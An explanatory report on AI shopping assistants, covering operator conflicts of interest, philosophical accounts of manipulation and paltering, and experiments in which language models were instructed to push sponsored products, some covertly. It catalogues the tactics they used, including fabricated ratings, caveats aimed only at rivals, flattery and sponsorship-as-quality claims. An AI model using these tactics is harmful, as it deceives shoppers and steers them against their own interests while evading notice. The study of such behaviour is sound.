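# AI shopping assistants that do not mislead or manipulate buyers: design, law, testing and detection

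## How AI shopping assistants work and who pays them

An AI shopping assistant is a program that helps a consumer choose a product through ordinary conversation. Some can also buy the product for the consumer. The consumer types something like "headphones for the train, about $100", and the assistant replies with a few products, reasons for choosing them and a way to order. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI all run such assistants, as do smaller firms and the American non-profit Consumer Reports.

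An AI shopping assistant is built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly, then trained further to answer questions. The model's built-in information comes from its training, so its prices quickly go out of date. The company that runs the assistant, its operator, therefore connects the model to web search, product data and sometimes a payment system. The operator also writes the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. The operator can use it to request short answers or a friendly tone, or to have the model mention a partner's products first.

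Most users pay nothing for the advice, and in many cases sellers pay the operator instead. Suppose two pairs of headphones would suit a shopper equally well. Pair A costs $100 and earns the operator nothing. Pair B costs $120, and its seller pays the operator a commission of 20% of the price, or $24. Good advice is to buy pair A, but the operator earns more if the shopper buys pair B, so the operator has a conflict of interest. The seller of pair B keeps $96 after the commission, less than the $100 the seller of pair A would receive, so the operator gets all of the extra $20 the shopper pays.

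### How many people shop this way

There are few good measurements of how much people use AI for shopping. The firmest comes from a study of real conversations by Chatterji and colleagues, which found that requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 (cited in Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*). That small share is of a very large total, since OpenAI puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week (*Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, November 2026). Amazon says that more than 400 million customers used its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, within twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*), though this presumably includes people who asked it only one question.

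*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

Surveys of plans for the 2026 holiday season differ much more. In a Bank of America survey, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier, and 17% planned to compare prices or deals with it, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*. YouGov found that 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to KPRC AM 950's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026). The marketing firm Impact's figure was 69% of US consumers, according to EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026).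 The three firms asked about different things, which probably explains part of the gap. All three also measured intentions, and Bank of America has no data on whether shoppers are using AI less. Among Bank of America's respondents who did not plan to use AI, more gave personal or ethical reasons (42%) than said they did not trust its recommendations (26%).

### One request, step by step

When a shopper asks for headphones, the assistant first has to work out what they need. ChatGPT combines the question with whatever it has stored about the user from earlier chats, according to OpenAI's help article *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. This can cause small mistakes. In OpenAI's example, a user who once said they dislike clowns asks for a dog costume and sees no clown costumes, though they might have liked one on the dog.

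Assistants also ask questions, though often late. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran 117 real shopping queries three times each on ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search. Among the answers that named a product or brand, 82% from ChatGPT, 94% from Gemini and 97% from AI Overviews also contained a clarifying question. So shoppers usually see names before they have said much about what they need. A question can also serve a commercial interest. "Would you go up to $130 for better sound?" sounds helpful, but it makes pair B an option.

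Next the assistant retrieves candidates from web pages and from product feeds, which are machine-readable lists of goods, prices and stock that sellers supply. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), Target, Best Buy, Wayfair and other large US retailers were connected to ChatGPT through feeds by March 2026, and shops that use Shopify were included automatically. Southern reported in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (September 2026) that ChatGPT was taking a growing share of its picks from such feeds. If the seller of pair A supplies no feed, or its feed lists last week's price, pair A can drop out here even though nobody decided against it, and no later step will bring it back.

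Commercial deals also affect which web sources the assistants use. OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit posts, and OpenAI has another with the publisher Axel Springer. Users see little of this sourcing. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues queried ChatGPT through its API, the interface for software developers, the search returned about 37 pages per question and the answer cited about three.

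The conflict of interest is easiest to write down for ranking. Suppose the assistant scores each pair by its worth to the shopper, minus its price, plus the operator's income multiplied by a weight *w*. The two pairs are worth the same to the shopper, but pair B costs $20 more and earns the operator $24 more, so it ranks first once *w* exceeds 20/24, or about 0.83. For that to happen, the operator would have to value its own dollar almost as highly as the shopper's. But if pair B cost $102 and still paid 20%, a weight of about 0.1 would be enough. Online catalogues contain many near-ties like this, and a slight preference for paying sellers can settle many of them. A sentence in the system prompt about favouring partners has a similar effect without a formula, but nobody can read off its weight.

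Recommendations also vary by chance. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a query to ChatGPT, two answers shared, on average, only 18% of their combined products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, a single answer that ranks pair B first is weak evidence of bias.

The model then describes what it has picked. ChatGPT rewrites product titles, summarises reviews and attaches labels such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI warns that these labels are not guarantees or verified statements; "Budget-friendly" may only mean that reviewers often mention good value. ChatGPT also stated a preference in the first person ("my pick would be") in 79% of the answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

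Chat differs most from older online advertising in how products are described. On a search page, the advertisement has its own slot, which users can scroll past or block. Salvi and colleagues point out that in a chat, the same model answers the question, selects the products and describes them. A model instructed to promote one pair of headphones can call its sound "richer" and leave the price for the last line. In their experiments, such persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored product (one whose seller pays for promotion or per sale), compared with high placement on a search page.

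The on-screen layout of the answer adds further distortions. The price that ChatGPT shows first is typically from the first merchant on its list, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may not be the lowest available. A shopper could see pair A at $115 when another shop sells it for $100, and pair B would then seem to cost only a little more.

Some assistants also take the payment. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, a "Buy" button inside the chat. Fortune (2025) reported that merchants paid a fee for it, which OpenAI said had no effect on the results. Six months later OpenAI gave up the first version and let merchants use their own checkouts. According to Sataua, by November 2026 OpenAI had a ChatGPT Wallet that let eligible users pay through an AI agent, and Meta's agent Muse could prepare purchases for the user to approve. Amazon has begun to let invited US customers reorder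 and buy by text message (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*). It has not said whether the replies will carry advertising.

An operator that earns a fee on purchases made inside the chat has a reason to prefer sellers who accept such purchases. Errors also do more harm at checkout. OpenAI advises users to confirm the final price, size and return policy with the merchant, but a shopper who lets the assistant handle payment may never visit the merchant's site.

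### How operators earn money

A retailer that runs an assistant earns a margin on each sale, the difference between what it pays for a product and what it charges. The retailer can have a conflict of interest even if no seller pays it for promotion, because one pair of headphones may earn it more than another.

Sponsored placement means that a seller pays for a prominent position. On Amazon, sellers bid for these positions in an auction and pay for each click. Amazon (2026) defended that system after the US Federal Trade Commission sued it for allegedly misleading advertisers about how the auction works. An operator that charges by the click earns money when a shopper clicks on a sponsored product, whether or not the shopper buys it.

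Commission depends on the sale, so the operator has a stake in the shopper's decision. Coupert, a free browser extension that finds coupons, earns 1 to 8% of sales from more than 76,000 partner retailers, according to Enterprise Times (2026). At those rates, pair B would bring in $1.20 to $9.60, so the $24 in the headphones example is high. Smaller commissions have still led to lawsuits. Coupons in the News (2025) describes suits accusing Honey, PayPal's coupon extension, of telling users they had the best available discount when it might offer only the coupons its retail partners wanted. Dozens of other suits make similar allegations against companies including Microsoft, Rakuten and Klarna.

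The remaining source of income is the user, who pays for a subscription or membership. This removes the most direct reason to prefer pair B, as long as sellers do not also pay the operator.

### Three kinds of assistant

Retailers' own assistants include Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. They help customers shop across the retailer's own range, according to AdExchanger's *Wizard Commerce Launches An AI Shopping Agent*, so they may never show a cheaper pair of headphones sold elsewhere. The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher worry in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that dominant retail platforms will use shopping agents to favour their own interests, and that a biased algorithm may be much harder to detect than a biased salesperson. Retailers do have an incentive to favour themselves. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy,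 told analysts in October 2026 that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who do not, Constantin reported. This does not show that the assistant causes the extra spending, because people who place large orders may be more likely to use it.

Retailers also have reason to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its site in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship once agents do the buying.

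General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer shopping questions along with every other kind, and search across many shops. Their operators can earn from advertising, commission or fees. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to Britain, Japan, Brazil and other countries by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads, and says that it labels them and keeps them separate from the answers. Ads appear most often beside requests for product recommendations, in 10 to 14% of sessions, according to research by Lurie and colleagues that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite. Only adults on the Free and Go plans see ads, so Plus subscribers can ask the same chatbot the same question without them.

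Independent agents paid by the buyer are the rarest kind. Consumer Reports runs AskCR, an adviser that draws on the organisation's own product tests. Paying members get unlimited use, and others get limited access. Consumer Reports buys every product it tests and accepts no advertising, according to its app description in WatchAware's *Consumer Reports*. The organisation has also built a prototype with a "Buy It For Me" button, which it presents in *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce*. It is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on agents that Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* calls "loyal by design". Coupert sells Coupert Pure, which promises no ads and no sponsored coupon results, although the company's free product relies on commission.

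Wizard (2026) calls itself an independent AI shopping agent and promises unbiased recommendations. It uses "independent" to mean that it is not tied to one retailer or one language model. The agent is free to use, and this definition leaves open who pays for it.

Shoppers also can't tell from a chatbot's brand alone whose agent they are talking to. Walmart has its own app inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September 2026. A user who clicks on an advertisement starts a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Business Agents followed in November. They answer from the seller's own information, "using guidelines you control", as OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* tells sellers. They are free to businesses at launch and open only to eligible US firms, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches Businesses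 In ChatGPT*. A shopper can now ask ChatGPT about headphones, click on an advertisement for pair B and continue the conversation with an agent that works for its seller.

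## Telling advice, persuasion and manipulation apart

The agent that works for the seller of pair B can still treat the shopper fairly. If pair B blocks more engine noise and the shopper travels by train, pointing this out gives the shopper a good reason to buy it. The agent can also falsely claim that only two pairs are left. Both statements steer the shopper towards pair B, so sales figures alone cannot distinguish them.

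Advice aims to help the shopper choose well by the shopper's own standards. Persuasion is an open attempt to change someone's mind that leaves them free to weigh the reasons and refuse. It often serves the speaker. Deception, in the usual philosophical sense, means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. An answer can also mislead unintentionally, by leaving the reader with a false belief. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. Manipulation is harder to define.

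### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main proposals, which define manipulation as hidden influence, as trickery, as pressure, or as influence that bypasses reason.

In the best-known version of the hidden-influence view, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulating people as influencing them in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits an assistant that lists pair B first because of the $24 commission, since the shopper sees the list but not the reason for its order. The view has trouble with guilt trips and nagging, which are easy to notice but commonly called manipulation. A defender can reply that someone who gives in to an obvious guilt trip has only acted on a bad reason, not been manipulated, but this excludes much of what the word ordinarily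 covers. Requiring only the intention to be hidden doesn't help much, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the intention. Covertness is still a useful warning sign. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes backfires.

On the trickery account, a manipulator makes someone's beliefs, emotions or attention go wrong. Robert Noggle proposed a standard for each in 1996: a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The attention standard is especially useful in chat. An answer that spends three sentences on pair B's carrying case and leaves the price to the end may contain nothing false, but it draws attention to the wrong thing. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it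 fails. One well-known gap is emotional blackmail, where the target may have every fact right.

The pressure account covers that case. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King illustrated it with a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The doctor has not convinced or forced the patient, but has made it awkward to say no. A shopping assistant does something similar if it answers "I'll take pair A" with "Are you sure you want to settle for worse sound?" and asks again a turn later. But an assistant that leaves out a fact puts no pressure on the buyer, and most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

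Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is either too narrow or too wide. Read literally, the definition covers little beyond hypnosis and the popular picture of subliminal advertising. It misses a shopper who hurries to buy pair B after reading a false stock notice, because the shopper reasoned well from a false premise. If bypassing reason means any influence that is not an argument, the definition also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as influence that makes a person's deliberation worse, but they then have to say which reasons the person should have followed.

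In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Adding hidden purposes to his account gives a definition that suits shopping assistants. Manipulation is steering that works by deceiving users, hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving users good reasons.

A list like this does not explain what its members have in common. Noggle has since proposed that they all induce some kind of mistake, while Shlomo Cohen denies that any strict definition can succeed. This disagreement matters less to someone judging an assistant than to a philosopher. Anne Barnhill suggests finding the feature of an influence that looks wrong, then asking whether it is a problem.

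A shopping assistant has to name some pair of headphones first, but it still matters whether the operator chose that pair for the commission. Some defenders of subtle steering argue that it is unavoidable because one product has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

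### Whether a model without intentions can manipulate

Philosophers developed these accounts mostly with people in mind. For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues look at incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A model has an incentive, in their sense, if influencing people would increase its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the model's answer to its reward that runs through the user. If an operator rewards its assistant for sales, weighted by commission, the path runs from the answer, through the shopper's opinion of pair B, to the purchase and the reward. An operator that takes commission but rewards the model only for accuracy still has a conflict of interest, but its model lacks this incentive. A line in the system prompt could still produce the same sales talk. Training on users' approval carries a different risk, because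 users may approve of wrong answers that sound confident.

An incentive to manipulate buyers does not prove that a model does so. The model may never learn to act on the incentive, and a model without one can still imitate manipulative writing in its training data.

Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. One promising test is to change the effects of the system's actions and check whether its behaviour adapts. With a shopping assistant, a tester could move the commission from pair B to pair A and see whether its praise shifts to pair A as well. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include a harmful answer that a model gives once by chance.

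Calling an influence covert requires specifying what the user is unaware of. Few shoppers know how a model was trained, but that alone doesn't make every answer manipulative. Asking users is also unreliable, because they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

Whether an assistant harms a shopper depends on what would have happened otherwise. A shopper who pays $20 more for equally good headphones is $20 worse off than with neutral advice. Real choices are less clear-cut, and people can disagree about whether to compare the assistant with a neutral one, a search page or no assistance. Manipulation also need not cause harm. A false stock notice deceives a shopper even if pair B is the better choice for them.

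Philosophers disagree about whether a model without intentions can manipulate. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests versions of a platform's interface and keeps whatever increases purchases. It could settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that it manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk avoids the difficulty by defining manipulation as influence that disregards whether it reveals good reasons to the target, which fits an algorithm that selects only for sales. Another view attributes the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system's intention can rest on its designer's, and that foreseeable harm may be enough.

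Klenk's answer and the careless-designer answer suit shopping assistants best. A shopper who believes a false stock notice is in the same position whether a person, a system prompt or a training run produced it, and the operator can test and correct the assistant in each case. Reviewers can therefore judge a transcript without considering intent, though intent still matters when deciding whom to blame and how severely.

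### How true sentences mislead

The hardest answers to judge contain no false sentence. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how listeners come to understand more than a speaker says. Conversation is usually a cooperative effort, he argued, and people expect each other to follow four kinds of rule, or maxims:

- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. An assistant breaks this maxim if it calls pair B's sound "richer" with no test or review to support it.
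- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. "From $120" breaks this maxim if the shopper cannot tell what the version on screen costs.

Listeners use these expectations to infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* discusses Grice's example of a driver who is low on gas and is told about a station around the corner. The driver will assume that the station is open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. Grice called such unstated meanings implicatures.

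Now suppose that reviewers of both pairs of headphones complain about ear pads that wear out within two years. A shopper asks which pair to buy, and the assistant mentions the problem with pair A but not with pair B. The shopper expects the assistant to give all the information the choice requires, so they wrongly conclude from its silence that pair B does not have the problem, even though everything the assistant said was true.

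*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) defines "paltering" as the active use of true statements to create a false impression, and distinguishes it from passively leaving something out. Here the true remark about pair A creates the false impression, since an answer that mentioned neither pair's ear pads would have favoured neither pair.

In the paper's later published version, Rogers and colleagues report that people who are paltered to focus on the false impression, and judge paltering especially unethical in reply to a direct question. Shopping assistants mostly answer direct questions, though people may judge software differently from human negotiators. One co-author, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she was involved in collecting data for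 one pilot study and none of the main experiments; the fourth did not know.

No answer can include everything, and one that tried would break the maxims of quantity and manner. An omission misleads when readers will draw a false conclusion from it. Grice contrasts speakers who quietly violate a maxim, and so may mislead, with those who openly opt out. An assistant can opt out by writing "I only search this shop's range" or "I have no durability data for pair B". Labelling an advertisement has a similar effect, because few people expect an advertisement to list a product's faults. Failing to mention the ear pads therefore implies much less in a labelled advertisement than in a recommendation.

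### Five cases

Someone judging a transcript can ask three questions:

1. What will an ordinary shopper believe after reading the answer, and is it true?
2. Does the shopper know about any payment that influenced the answer?
3. Does the answer rely on haste, guilt, flattery or another weakness in place of a reason?

One bad result is enough to fail the answer. The judge often can't decide from the transcript alone, because they also need the product data, the stock records and a list of paying sellers.

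The first example is an assistant that writes "Only two left" when the shop does have two. This hurries the shopper, so it might count as manipulation on the pressure account or on the loose version of bypassing reason. It does not count on the trickery account, because the belief is true and some urgency is appropriate. The notice is fair if the number matters to the choice. If new stock arrives tomorrow, the notice is a palter, because the true number suggests a false need to hurry. An assistant also palters if it gives stock levels only for sponsored products, since shoppers may assume that everything else is plentiful.

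If the shop has two hundred pairs, the notice is false, and it counts as manipulation on every account except the one that requires manipulation to literally bypass reason. A true notice would have the same wording, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by checking the stock record.

Giving a caveat only for the unsponsored product, as in the ear-pad example, counts as trickery and hidden influence but involves no pressure. A review can easily miss it, because each sentence passes a fact-check. To catch it, a reviewer has to list each product's known faults and then check which of them the answer mentions.

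An argument fitted to the shopper's stated needs is normally good advice. For example, the shopper mentions trains, and the assistant replies that pair B blocks more low-frequency noise. If this is true and the answer leaves out nothing important, the argument itself is unobjectionable under all four accounts. But if an undisclosed commission influenced the choice of product, the answer is objectionable because it has a hidden purpose.

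The problem is subtler if the assistant would have argued for pair B whatever the shopper had said. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". An assistant that praises pair B's noise blocking to commuters and its light weight to runners, and never recommends pair A, fits that description. It would be manipulative on Klenk's account, but perhaps not on the trickery account if each argument is sound. The pattern would not be visible in any single transcript, which is one reason to test assistants with many different shoppers.

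The last case is a labelled advertisement in warm language, such as "Sponsored: let pair B's velvety sound carry you home". This counts as manipulation only under the loose version of the "bypassing reason" definition, which would also count dressing up for an interview as manipulation. The advertisement is acceptable if shoppers notice and understand the label. But the label would not make it acceptable to include a false claim, or to aim the same warmth at someone who has just told the assistant that they are lonely.

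### What users notice

Research on dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, began with page layouts and buttons. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extended the term to conversation in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They drew up a list of patterns from earlier research, revised it by coding 482 reported incidents involving chatbots or language models, and ended with eleven in five categories. The shopping examples below are illustrations, not incidents from the study.

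| Category | Patterns | How it might look in a shopping chat |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and outcome | Brand favouritism; simulated authority | Promoting pair B without disclosing the commission; posing as a hearing specialist |
| Content and belief | Sycophantic agreement; ideological steering | Endorsing a poor choice because the shopper already likes it |
| Engagement and behaviour | Interaction padding; excessive flattery; simulated emotional and sexual intimacy | Asking needless questions; praising the shopper's taste |
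| Privacy and data | Unprompted intimacy probing; behavioural profiling via dialogue | Asking about a break-up; inferring how much the shopper can afford |
| Transparency and accountability | Opaque training data sources; opaque reasoning processes | Inventing a test result to justify a recommendation |

The researchers then interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29. Each participant read eleven scenarios, one per dark pattern, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one in random order. The interviewers asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive, without revealing that one reply contained a dark pattern. In the brand favouritism scenario, a user asks what colour of light helps with falling asleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps with prices.

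Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed the brand favouritism and 29 noticed the simulated authority, a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed the padding and 17 the flattery, which some took for ordinary thoroughness or politeness. Shi and colleagues report conflicting overall figures, with recognition in 310 of 374 comparisons (83%) but an average of roughly 7.5 of the 11 patterns per person (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had defined the pattern.

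Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of those 310 comparisons, even though they had noticed the manipulation. Only one of the 31 who spotted the brand favouritism did so. Participants also disagreed about who was responsible for the fake counsellor, with 22 blaming the company, 8 the model and 2 the user.

Shoppers would probably notice less than the participants, who had a neutral reply to compare with the manipulative one and a question that invited suspicion. A list of lamps is also unexpected in an answer about sleep, while somebody asking for headphones expects brands and prices. And when a shopper reads that pair A's ear pads wear out, nothing on the screen suggests that pair B's do too.

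## What experiments show about steering shoppers

Shi and colleagues had people judge replies in made-up scenarios. To measure how much an assistant can influence what people buy, researchers have to vary the advice people get and let them choose for themselves. Four experiments published between 2024 and 2026 do this, with e-books, clothing, an imaginary purchase and investment funds.

### The e-book experiment

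Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to each pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The titles came from reader-made lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s and cost between $2.99 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. They got its price in cash instead because of a logistical problem, which the researchers learned of only after collecting the data.

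The software randomly designated one in five displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and a participant who ignored promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

There were five groups of about 400 people:

- **Search with placement:** an ordinary search page showed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top and no label.
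- **Chat with placement:** an assistant showed books in a row that users could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, but every book kept its neutral catalogue description.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade users to choose the sponsored book.
- **Persuasion with labels:** the researchers also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked those products "Sponsored".
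- **Subtle persuasion:** the instructions told the model to persuade without letting the user notice.

Each participant in a chat group talked to one of five models, assigned at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235B.

The main outcome was the sponsored selection rate, here the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Detection accuracy was the share of the products a person named that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

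| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the assistant to persuade added another 34.4 points. In the chat group with placement but no instruction to persuade, 73.2% of people chose a book without a sponsor. If the persuasion put nobody off sponsored books, it won over nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

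"Nearly tripled" compares persuasion with search promotion that hardly worked in this experiment. The top positions on the search page had no detectable effect, since 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance. A real shop would pick sponsored products that fit the search, so its top positions would probably work better and the ratio would be smaller.

### Labels and warnings

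The sponsored selection rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning than without them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The experiment was too small to rule out that the labels helped somewhat. The group with labels took part in February 2026, about two weeks after the group without them, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one between people randomised at the same time.

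Even at the most favourable end of that range, a fall of 15.2 points, 46% of people would still choose a sponsored book, far above the 26.8% who did so when the chatbot only placed it first.

One likely reason is that the model wrote almost the same text, with the same praise and caveats, whether or not the label was present. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants registered the label as a fact about the book but didn't use it to judge the chatbot's arguments. From a "Sponsored" tag on pair B of the headphones, a shopper would learn that its seller had paid, but not that the warning about pair A's ear pads was part of the same promotion. The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient, and suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims.

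### How few people noticed

Detection accuracy under open persuasion was only 17.9%, mainly because few participants suspected any bias. Just 22.3% reported it, but about 80% of the products those participants named were sponsored.

About 11% of people in the two placement groups also reported bias. In the search group, the people who reported it did little better than chance at guessing which products the system had favoured. Some of these reports probably reflect a general suspicion of online shops. With subtle persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is not statistically different from the placement groups. The instruction to be subtle reduced sponsored selections by about a third, but they were still well above the level for placement alone, and subtle persuasion aroused hardly more suspicion than a neutral list. An operator worried about complaints might accept fewer sponsored selections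 in order to avoid suspicion.

The result for the group with labels is harder to interpret. About 60% of these people reported no bias, although the researchers had warned them and the labels were on the screen. Some may have missed the labels. Others may have thought that an openly labelled advertisement is not "bias", in which case their answers reflect how they use the word.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 and then chose between two products in an imaginary purchase. The assistant asked about their preferences and quietly favoured one product, under instructions not to lie. About 61% noticed the attempt, a much larger share than in the e-book experiment. One-sided praise is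 easier to spot with two products than in a catalogue of thousands, which may explain much of the difference.

Werner and colleagues reversed the direction of the steering for some participants and estimated that about 36% of people would change their choice when the direction changed. Noticing the steering did not protect people very well, since the effect was weaker among those who noticed but still statistically significant.

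### How the models persuaded

Two of the researchers on the e-book experiment read samples of the conversations and sorted the models' sales techniques into eleven strategies. Six make the sponsored product look better, and five make its rivals look worse. The examples below apply the strategies to the headphones.

| Strategy | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Praises the product more strongly than the catalogue supports | "Pair B will transform your commute" |
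| Social proof | Uses popularity as a reason to buy | "With 50,000 buyers, pair B is a safe choice" |
| Personalisation | Ties the product to what the user has said | "You mentioned trains, and pair B could have been made for you" |
| Embellishment | States praise from others that is plausible but impossible to check against the catalogue | "Critics regard pair B as a classic" |
| Hard fabrication | Makes a positive claim that the product data contradict | "Rated 4.8" when the rating is 3.9 |
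| Sponsorship legitimisation | Presents sponsorship as a sign of quality | "Pair B is sponsored because listeners love it" |
| Active hedging | Adds caveats or warnings that put the user off | "Pair A is decent, but it may not suit you" |
| Understated description | Describes the product in a flat, minimal way | "Pair A is a set of over-ear headphones" |
| Negative contrast | Compares the product unfavourably with another recommendation | "Pair A sounds thin beside pair B" |
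| Negative embellishment | States criticism from others that is plausible but impossible to check | "Some owners find pair A tiring to wear" |
| Negative fabrication | Makes a negative claim that the product data contradict | "Mixed reviews" when nearly all are good |

Three newer language models then labeled these strategies in all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion groups. A strategy counted only if all three models labeled it. The models' labels agreed well with those of the two researchers on a test sample of 75 descriptions.

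Under open persuasion, strong praise was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. Personalisation was 65 points more common, embellishment 43 and social proof 33. Outright false praise was rare, with a gap of only 3 points. Descriptions of the other books included caveats 55 points more often and were flat 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Without an instruction to persuade, the model's wording showed almost none of these differences.

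Salvi and colleagues next asked which strategies predicted a sponsored choice. For each conversation they took the share of sponsored descriptions that used a strategy and subtracted the share of other descriptions that used it. They reversed the sign for the five negative strategies, so that a higher number always meant more help for the sponsor. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*D*₁ + *b*₂*D*₂ + … + *b*₁₁*D*₁₁ + adjustments for group and model

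*Y* is 1 if the person chose a sponsored book and 0 if not, each *D* is the difference for one strategy, and each *b* measures how strongly that strategy is associated with a sponsored choice. Caveats about rivals had the strongest association, at 20.9 percentage points. Other things being equal, a user was about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the model gave caveats about every rival and never about a sponsored book than if it gave them equally for both. The figure was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 11.8 for personalisation. Strong praise had no significant association with choice.

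These are associations, because the models chose their own tactics during each conversation. Suppose a user asks for a short novel and the sponsored book is the only short one. The model can truthfully warn that the others are long, but this user would probably have picked the short book anyway. In the equation, the choice would still count in the caveat's favor. The researchers could have avoided this by randomly choosing which conversations allowed caveats, but they did not.

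The result for praise is weak because nearly every sponsored book got strong praise, leaving few conversations without it for comparison. The data are consistent with praise having no effect or a large one. Salvi and colleagues write that the models' power comes more from disparaging the alternatives than from promoting the sponsored product, but this analysis can't establish that. The result for flat descriptions, the second-best predictor, is also somewhat uncertain, because the two human coders agreed less about them than about any other strategy.

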